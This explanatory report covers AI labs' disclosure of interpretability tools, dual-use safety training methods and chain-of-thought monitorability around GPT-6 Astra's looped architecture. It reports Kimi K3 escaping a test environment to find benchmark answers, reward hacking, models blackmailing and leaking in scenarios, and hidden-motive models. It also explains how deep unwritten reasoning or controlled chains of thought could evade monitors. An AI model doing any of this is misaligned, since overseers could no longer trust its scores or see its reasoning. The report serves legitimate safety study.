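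Anthropic tested NLAs on a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. But according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the NLA descriptions were right about general topics 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. The researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other methods.

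NLAs are the hardest of the three tools to share. A company can publish a probe's formula and keep w private. But an NLA's two parts are copies of the model with altered weights, one complete and the other containing every layer up to the one under study, so releasing Claude's NLA would come close to releasing Claude itself.

The descriptions are ordinary sentences, so Anthropic can quote them without revealing the model's width or depth. But they can reveal something about training. The model with the hidden motive was trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. Its NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study by name, although the text used to train the NLA never did. An outsider with an NLA for a commercial model might find traces of its real training documents in the same way.

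### What companies publish and what they leave out

Google DeepMind has also released sparse autoencoders and related interpretability tools, called Gemma Scope, for its open-weight Gemma models. Axios describes the December 2025 release as the largest open set of such tools so far. Anyone can already read Gemma's width and depth from its weights, so the tools expose nothing new about its architecture.

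OpenAI released only part of its work on sparse autoencoders. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* announced the release of code and complete autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an old open model. For GPT-4, OpenAI offered only a viewer for looking at the features. The other companies set similar limits on what they released.

| Research | What the company published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, features in Claude 3 Sonnet | The autoencoder's design, the number of features, the use of the "middle layer" | The model's width and depth |
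| Gao and colleagues, features in GPT-4 | The method, the number of features, the layer as a fraction (five-sixths), a viewer, and code and autoencoders for GPT-2 small | GPT-4's width and depth, and its autoencoder |
| Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Complete tools for open-weight models | Anything about Gemini |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe on Claude | The formula, the training objective and its main settings, the results of attacks and live traffic | The number of layers, the width, the probe's cost on Claude |
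| Kramár and colleagues, probes on Gemini | Formulas, training settings, amounts of data, the layer as a fraction (halfway) | The width, the layer number, the prompts that generated test attacks |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs for Claude | The method, prompts, example descriptions, the layer as a fraction (two-thirds for most tests), and code and NLAs for open models | Claude's width and depth, and its NLAs |

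From the fractions, readers can work out roughly where to look in their own models, but not how many layers the original has. Companies treat compute figures in much the same way. An all-layer probe needs about 2 × layers × width operations per token, so stating the number for Claude would have revealed its depth multiplied by its width. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculated it for Google's open Gemma 3 27B and got about 377,000 operations, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used that Gemma model to show how much compute an NLA needs. The reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

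OpenAI used a ratio to report how much its autoencoder misses without revealing how much computing power went into GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Companies also have a security reason to keep the weights of a working probe private. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew how defences worked got past most existing ones. A company willing to reveal its model's width might therefore still withhold the probe's weights.

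### What readers lose

Leaving out a model's width can make a result hard to interpret. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how many features Anthropic had used for each number in an activation. Earlier work had mostly used ratios such as 2 or 8. The post assumed that Claude 3 Sonnet was as wide as GPT-3, about 12,000, which gave a ratio of about 2,800. A reader thought a width of 8,200 was more likely, based on an open model with 70 billion parameters.

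As an upper limit, the post assumed that Sonnet had a trillion parameters and 96 layers, which by the rule above gives a width of about 30,000. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 1,100 to 4,100. This whole range is far above earlier practice, so the general conclusion holds, but nobody outside Anthropic could use the ratio to choose the right number of features for another model.

People in the same discussion also disagreed about the method's reliability. The post took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from its smallest autoencoder, which had 1 million features, and looked for counterparts in the list from the largest one. It found 7 counterparts. If the method finds different features each time, a company can't count on it to find a dangerous one. A reader replied that Anthropic's list was probably incomplete and was 80% confident that at least some of the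 missing features would be in the full set. Neither could check without Anthropic's help.

Small choices in training can also determine whether a method works. Kramár and colleagues at Google trained a simple linear probe on the open model Gemma 2 9B, using a setup they had designed for larger probes. The probe scored 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Other researchers had scored 0.95 with logistic regression, which uses essentially the same formula. Kramár and colleagues attributed the gap to settings such as the learning rate. A reader who had only the formula could choose similarly poor settings and conclude that probes don't work.

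But a company can publish a learning rate without revealing its model's architecture, as Kramár and colleagues did. Much of what other researchers need to build a method themselves can be published in the same way. Secrecy becomes a problem when they want to check the original result. To confirm that Anthropic's probe catches what the company says it catches, an outsider would need the probe's weights and Claude's activations, and the activations alone would reveal the model's width.

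### Does a published method work on another company's model?

A probe's exact weights are the numbers that would expose a company most if published, but they would do little for a competitor's safety. Two models of the same width can arrange their concepts differently because they start training from different random numbers and learn from different data. The direction in Gemini's activations that signals a cyberattack would have no particular meaning in Claude's, so a competitor has to train its own probe or autoencoder.

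The best layer can differ too. In Anthropic's test with the hidden motive, an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint described the motive, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the same model mentioned some of the resulting habits but never the motive. In a rival's model, the useful layer might be at a third position. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times, so it has no single activation at a given layer. Size matters as well, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same accuracy.

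A company that publishes a method for reading a model's internals might give up some secrecy, and its rivals might still have to redesign the method. One comparison gives this some support. Google's researchers tested a type of probe that Anthropic had proposed in 2025, which takes the highest value of a running average of the scores. On Google's cyberattack data, its weighted error was 8.6%, compared with 2.6% for the version Google selected. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Google's data and the kind of misuse it was trying to detect also differed from Anthropic's.

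A probe's general design can still be useful to another company when the model's dimensions are secret. Google's team tried Anthropic's probe, found its weakness and built a better one without knowing the width or depth of any Claude model. Kramár and colleagues could also explain why the two companies gave opposite advice about storing activations on disk. Anthropic's probes read every layer, which takes far more storage than the single layer Google's probes read.

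OpenAI's work on GPT-4 likewise started from an autoencoder design that Anthropic had published. In that design, many features stopped responding to any input during training. Only 12 million features were still active in Anthropic's autoencoder with 34 million. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the starting weights and the training objective, and only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder were inactive. They published both changes, so Anthropic could use them, and neither company revealed its model's dimensions.

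The fear that publication does more harm than good is therefore strongest for methods that depend on an unusual architecture. A company that uses a probe or a sparse autoencoder on a fairly standard transformer can describe the method well enough for a rival to rebuild it without revealing the model's width or depth.

### Are open-weight models a good enough substitute?

If methods work in broadly the same way on different models, companies could do their public research on open-weight models, which would let anyone repeat the work in full, and say nothing about their own. Several results support this approach. Gao and colleagues report that the findings they tested on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4 were qualitatively similar, despite the enormous difference in size. NLAs worked on three Claude models of different sizes and on open models from Google and Meta. Chalnev, a researcher outside Anthropic,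 independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

The details carry over less well. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on both Gemini and Gemma 2 9B. On Gemini, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, so the researchers chose a version with ten-token windows. On Gemma, the attention probe scored slightly higher than the windowed version, 0.983 against 0.979. A company that had tested only on Gemma would have had no reason to pick the probe that worked best on Gemini. Again, the data differed along with the model. The Gemma tests used public datasets in which the test examples resembled the training examples, so the lesson may be more about realistic data than about architecture. Companies are reluctant to share realistic data too, since some of it, in Google's case, came from users.

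The quality of the features can also fall as models grow. Gao and colleagues reported that many of the features they found responded to a mixture of unrelated things, especially in GPT-4. Results from GPT-2 small alone would have made the method look more finished than it was. OpenAI published results for both models, so readers could see the difference, though they could rerun only the GPT-2 small experiment.

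Studying open-weight models can't answer questions about a particular commercial model. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Anyone who relies on Claude's test results needs to know this, and a study of an open-weight model such as Gemma could not have shown it.

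Publishing what these methods find can reveal problems in a model's training as well as the method itself. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker. Anthropic's researchers searched the training data and found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. When Anthropic published this explanation, it disclosed a fault in its training data, though it kept Claude's width and depth private.

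## When does a safety training method give away how to build a better model?

Many safety methods change how a model is trained. For example, Anthropic traced the stray Russian answers of an early Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data, and removing such a fault requires changing the training. Unlike a probe, which is applied to a finished model, a training method is part of how the model is made, so a company can explain it only by describing some of the data, reward signals or training stages it uses. A rival may learn from this how the company trains, and may also get a technique that makes its own model more useful as well as safer. Researchers call such a technique dual-use.

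### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Pre-training teaches a model to continue a text, not to do what a user asks, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way round this problem, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The first experiments used simulated robots and video games. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps:

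1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. A reward model r learns to score the preferred answer higher, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Here π is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π₀ is the probability it gave after step 1, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. Without the penalty, the model would find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

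OpenAI published these formulas, much of the guidance it gave its roughly 40 labellers, and the number of prompts in each step (about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000). It did not publish the labellers' comparisons. A competitor could still gain a lot from the paper, which showed that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3's pre-training needed.

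### The dispute over RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, making reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method from alignment research, part of a successful product. In 2023 Christiano, who had left OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post that drew a long debate in its comments. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot judge, until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He also argued that more ambitious safety proposals use the same parts, especially a reward learned from a costly human overseer.

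Christiano thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good answers, as in step 1, worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that if safety researchers had avoided it, the public would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have come later but more abruptly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

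One critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. After ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, the critic raised that estimate by half. Another commenter compared the $10 billion with the critic's own figure for total investment, $200 billion to $500 billion, and concluded that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra investment would speed up AI three to five times as much as other investment, because more of it would go directly into building advanced systems.

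Much of the disagreement was about whether ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF or because it was free and easy to use. The commenters compared two earlier models, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on outputs that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. One side called the difference "real but modest", while a user who had tried the older model found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The InstructGPT results partly support both sides, since people preferred the RLHF models to models trained only by imitation, but imitation had already produced a large improvement over plain GPT-3.

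The critics also argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved little by doing it first, and if not, they are responsible for the acceleration. The reply in the thread was that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit outweighed the harm, since nobody in the exchange quantified the gain to safety.

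The argument was mostly about whether to do the research at all. On the question of publishing it, the critic said that when ChatGPT came out, five years after the first paper, no other capability-focused laboratory had its own RLHF operation except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. This was too strong, because DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT's release. But if the claim is even roughly true, most rivals knew the method and did little with it until a product showed its value. A company that kept the paper secret but still released ChatGPT would have given them much of the same encouragement.

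### Replacing human labels with written rules

RLHF relies on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced the human judgments about harmfulness with a list of written principles but kept those about helpfulness. The model first answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles. The developer uses its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

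To use this method, another company needs the principles, the prompts that ask for criticism and revision, and the order of the stages, all of which Anthropic published. These reveal almost nothing about the model's architecture. They show how Anthropic wanted the model to behave, which customers could already partly see. Rivals gained more from learning that a model can do the work of paid labellers, because they can use the same procedure to reward good code or persuasive advertising. Anthropic later complained that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which would be a version of the same idea using a competitor's model.

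OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, applies written rules to models that reason before they answer. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a reasoning model, puts the relevant safety policy in its prompt and collects its reasoning and answers.
2. A judge model that also has the policy scores these examples, and the developer keeps the best.
3. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
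4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge rewards answers that comply with the policy.

In the last step, the judge doesn't see the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to avoid rewarding a chain of thought that merely looked good. But the third step does shape the reasoning, so the method partly conflicts with OpenAI's earlier argument for leaving the chain of thought untrained.

OpenAI could describe these stages without giving away much of competitive value because they start from a finished reasoning model. It did not publish how it had built that model, which was the more valuable secret in 2024. It also had a reason to keep the training examples private, because they contain full chains of thought that a rival could use for distillation. Readers could apply the method to their own reasoning model but could not repeat OpenAI's experiment.

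### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through mistakes that cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards the model based only on its final answer, so it rewards those mistakes too. In process supervision, people mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their marks.

OpenAI compared process supervision with outcome supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. The process-supervised reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome-supervised one did so for 72.4%. OpenAI also released the 800,000 step-by-step labels used to train the process-supervised model, so rivals got the expensive data as well as the finding.

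OpenAI presented the work as relevant to alignment because the method rewards reasoning that people have approved. Safety measures often make a model less useful, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI said that this method had a negative alignment tax, meaning it made the model more useful, and hoped that this would encourage others to adopt it. Gains of this kind are what worry people about dual-use research, but here the gain was an argument for publishing.

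Rivals may have gained less than the scores suggest. DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step and judge whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek trained R1's mathematical reasoning mainly on automatic checks of the final answer.

### Fixes for reward hacking

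Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its program has to pass. Models can behave similarly in evaluations. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

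Fixing reward hacking almost always makes a model more capable too, because a model that can't pass by cheating has to learn the task. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why companies keep safety work private, uses such fixes as its example of safety research that makes models more useful and that a firm may therefore not want to share.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai needed more practice tasks to train its open-weight model GLM-5.3 than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's work. Z.ai built the grader without showing it the reference solution, and counted its verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

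Another developer could use that rule after reading one sentence. The rule is part of Z.ai's training recipe, and it helps with any task that a grader can score. The tasks and graders are harder to replace, and a researcher would need them to measure how much cheating the rule prevented.

Researchers who work only on capability publish similar techniques under other names. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, treats the hackability of a training environment as a question of task quality and groups it with work that exposes weak tests in coding benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists a shared platform for checking environment quality among changes that made the gains from reinforcement learning more predictable, but it doesn't explain how the checks work.

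Some fixes reveal much less. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When the training prompt said that exploiting loopholes in the tasks was acceptable, the models still cheated but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic could publish this instruction without releasing its coding tasks, and the instruction gives rivals little commercial advantage because it doesn't stop the cheating.

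### Removing dangerous material from the training data

The methods described so far change what the developer rewards. A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the training data that teaches it. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove refusals that the developer added later.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both the material and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

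Moonshot then gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program. The task was to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%. The other scores below come from a benchmark table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the release of the weights.

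| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | not given | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with security data | 90.5 | not given | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | not given | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not given | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 100 | 42.4 |

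The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. The closed models did better on the two other tests, which is consistent with that aim.

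Moonshot disclosed the stages at which it removed data, the kind of data it kept, the design of the test and both results. This is more than most companies publish about the effect of a filter. However, Maier found no information on the training data or the computing power. Another developer would have to work out how to recognise security-related material and how much of it to discard. Outsiders would need the internal test and the unfiltered model to confirm the 9.5-point reduction.

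TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights became public in early November. The release let IT之家 report that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses about 104 billion at a time, and replaces some attention layers with a type that uses fewer computing resources. Moonshot disclosed the architecture, which closed developers guard, but kept the details of a safety filter private.

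A 2025 study by the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute is an example of fuller disclosure. The researchers wanted models without knowledge useful for biological weapons. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, they used a keyword list and a classifier to remove 8% to 9% of the training data, then trained new models from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of further training.

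The Oxford team's better result does not mean that Moonshot filtered badly. The Oxford team trained small models and filtered from the start, while Moonshot built on Kimi K3 and filtered only later stages of training. The skills also differ, since a model can be good at general science without virology papers, but finding a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing a program.

A published filter can also help a rival or an attacker, because a classifier built to find dangerous documents for deletion can find them for someone who wants to train on them. A competitor can learn from Moonshot's two scores alone that security data adds 9.5 points on a test of exploiting software. Z.ai instead reduced the danger by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which didn't require disclosing anything about its data.

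### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety method also makes models more capable, a company can present ordinary progress as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks would allow this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and gave each model one capabilities score.

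The researchers next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and one near 0 means that capability says little about the safety score.

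MT-Bench, which scores conversations according to human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In these older models, two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with each other. This supports one point made by critics of RLHF, that training a model to please its users is hard to separate from making it a better product.

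However, the study compared models, not training methods. A high correlation shows that a developer can raise a safety score by building a stronger model, but not that a rival would get a stronger model by copying a particular safety method.

Later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU. The headline score also had a basic flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

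More capable models were also somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than general progress would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a stronger model can be less safe simply because it can do more harm. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at hacking as it got better at coding.

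### Publish or hold back?

Some people conclude that companies should keep dual-use methods private, because every developer can use a published method and the most reckless may use it only to build a stronger model. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that this can justify secrecy. It also mentions that secrecy could have a side benefit, because companies that can't copy one another's safety work must each pay for their own safety team. Those teams would understand their methods better, and paying for them would leave less money for capability research.

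The essay mainly argues against withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". Rivals then release models that the withheld method would have made safer, several teams repeat the same work, and a company with lower standards may win the race. The company that withholds a dual-use method can still use it to improve its own products. Something similar may already happen with self-driving cars. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which interviewees described safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage.

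Keeping a safety training method secret slows AI development much less if the company keeps using it, and a company that has learned how to prevent reward hacking has a strong commercial reason to do so. This makes it hard to distinguish secrecy meant to avoid speeding up AI development from ordinary protection of a trade secret. The case for secrecy is more convincing when the company gives up the benefit itself, or when the details would mainly help attackers, as with a classifier that detects material about computer hacking.

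Christiano defended publication in general by arguing that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up, so their accidental contribution to capability is a small part of the total. That argument has become less plausible since 2023 for companies that now do much of their safety training in the same stage as their most valuable capability training. But the history of RLHF suggests that rivals won't necessarily be quick to exploit what they read. If most of them ignored a published method for five years, the paper did little in that time to speed them up or to make their models safer.

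## What have firms revealed when a safety claim depended on architecture or pretraining?

A company can explain a training method such as RLHF without describing the model it trains, because the method works on many models. Avoiding such a description is harder when a safety claim concerns one particular model. OpenAI faced this problem twice in 2026. In September, critics asked whether the architecture of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, let the model reason where monitors could not see it, and OpenAI answered with a ratio. In November, OpenAI proposed limits on AI development based on a measure of pretraining that companies normally keep to themselves, and it supported the proposal with actual figures.

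### The report about Astra

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before each output token. The site cited inside information and said the design could hide some or all of the model's reasoning, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

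Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, collected some of the first reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, feared that the technique could destroy monitorability, but added that the site's source had said OpenAI was limiting its use. Marcus accepted that reading a model's chain of thought is an imperfect way to monitor the model, but thought it too valuable to give up for better performance.

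The red line came partly from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that warned that monitorability may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

### Running the same layers more than once

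In an ordinary transformer, activations pass through each layer once to produce a token. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers AI, explained recurrent depth using a four-layer model. Normally the activations follow the path 1-2-3-4, for a depth of four. If the model instead sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2 twice, the path is 1-2-3-2-3-2-3-4 and the depth is eight. The looped model has the weights of four layers but needs the computing power of eight.

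Depth matters to an overseer because it limits how many steps of reasoning a model can do in sequence without writing anything down. Attention lets a layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers computed there, so attention does not raise this limit. A model that needs more steps has to write a token and start again from the first layer with that token in its input.

Suppose that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 sequential steps. A model with a depth of 100 needs ten passes, so it has to write out nine intermediate results, and a monitor could detect the plan at any of them. At a depth of 200, it needs five passes and writes out only four. At a depth of 1,000, it could finish the plan before writing anything. The intermediate results would exist only as activations, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. The danger would be the same whether the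 model reached that depth by looping 100 layers ten times or by having 1,000 different layers.

Looping is also a limited way to improve a model. An additional layer gives the model new weights in which to store knowledge, while a repeated layer reuses existing ones. The blog's author asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to compare the two. Its answer, which is a guess and not a measurement, was that doubling the depth by looping was worth 0.03 of a model generation, and doubling the number of real layers about 0.25. Every loop also uses computing power on every token, leaving less for a longer chain of thought. A company therefore has commercial reasons not to loop very many times, at least with current training methods.

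### What "within a factor of two" reveals

After the release, Pachocki said he wanted to avoid a race into unmonitorability set off by confused reporting. He stated that in current frontier models, including Astra, "the depth of the computation graph" was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The computation graph is the full set of calculations that produce a token, and its depth is the longest chain of steps in it. His statement therefore puts a ceiling on Astra's depth:

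depth of Astra ≤ 2 × depth of GPT-4

If this is right, it rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that loops its layers hundreds of times and hardly needs to write out its reasoning. It also makes the change look less unusual, since GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and few people treated that doubling as a threat to oversight. As Astral Codex Ten reconstructed the argument, a rival might have built an ordinary transformer as deep as Astra without anyone objecting.

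But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the ceiling is unknown. Astra's depth could be up to 192 layers if GPT-4 had 96, like GPT-3, or up to 240 if GPT-4 had 120, the blog's illustrative guess. The ratio also leaves out how many different layers Astra has, how many times it runs them and whether it runs them more often on harder problems.

A competitor learns very little from such a statement. The rule for estimating a model's size from its width and depth counts only distinct layers, and a depth of 240 could come from 240 layers or from 80 layers run three times, which at the same width would have a third of the parameters. The ratio also does not show that Astra uses looping. The blog treated looping as settled, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called the details of the architecture rumours about a week after the release.

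The statement about Astra is useful only to someone who trusts OpenAI's count and believes that GPT-4's unwritten reasoning was harmless. It also concerns only the number of steps. A better-trained model can do more in each step, so Astra could do much more unwritten reasoning than GPT-4 even at the same depth.

### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thought the critics were wrong to blame looping. As 华尔街见闻 summarises his essay, Astra's system card acknowledges that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but there is no evidence that looping is responsible. He thought it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs to write out less reasoning. In OpenAI's previous model family, he pointed out, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance,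 and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

Raschka also traced looping back to the Universal Transformer of 2018 and listed recent examples, including the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro. If The Information's report was right, it exposed OpenAI's decision to use a published idea in a leading product, not a new invention. Knowing this could help a competitor decide which of many published ideas to try. Because looping is already public, outsiders can also study its effects on other models without learning anything about Astra.

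His explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because a monitor has less to read when a model writes less, whether the cause is looping or greater ability. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of the problem to greater ability and lists other possible causes for the rest. Its main concern is how much OpenAI relies on the chain of thought. OpenAI used it to investigate an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and three parts of Astra's system card rely on it for key evidence of the model's alignment. If Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

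Researchers could settle the question directly by training two models that differ only in whether they loop and comparing how well a monitor catches their misbehaviour. They can do this with small open models, but for a model like Astra, only OpenAI has the training recipe and could afford the experiment.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI published its own research on the subject two months later. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. They measured monitorability indirectly, through two abilities that could weaken it:

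- No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do a task this way gives a monitor nothing to read.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can change what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. A model that is good at this could leave out the part that matters.

Wang and colleagues found that models can do more without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and also with "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers build more intelligent systems.

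This supports part of Raschka's view, because better pretraining alone makes a model less dependent on written reasoning. It also goes against any claim that architecture makes no difference. The study's summary groups all architectural changes together, but settling the argument about Astra requires knowing whether looping is one of them and how large its effect was. A competitor would want the same details, since a change that improves reasoning without a chain of thought also saves computing power.

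The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor. The two abilities are therefore warning signs, but a rise in either does not prove that monitoring has begun to fail.

An outsider can check some of this without knowing how a model works inside. If a company lets customers turn off written reasoning, anyone can give the model hard problems in that mode and compare its results with those of earlier models. The comparison would show how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but not whether that ability came from looping, more layers or better pretraining.

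### Could companies agree to keep reasoning readable?

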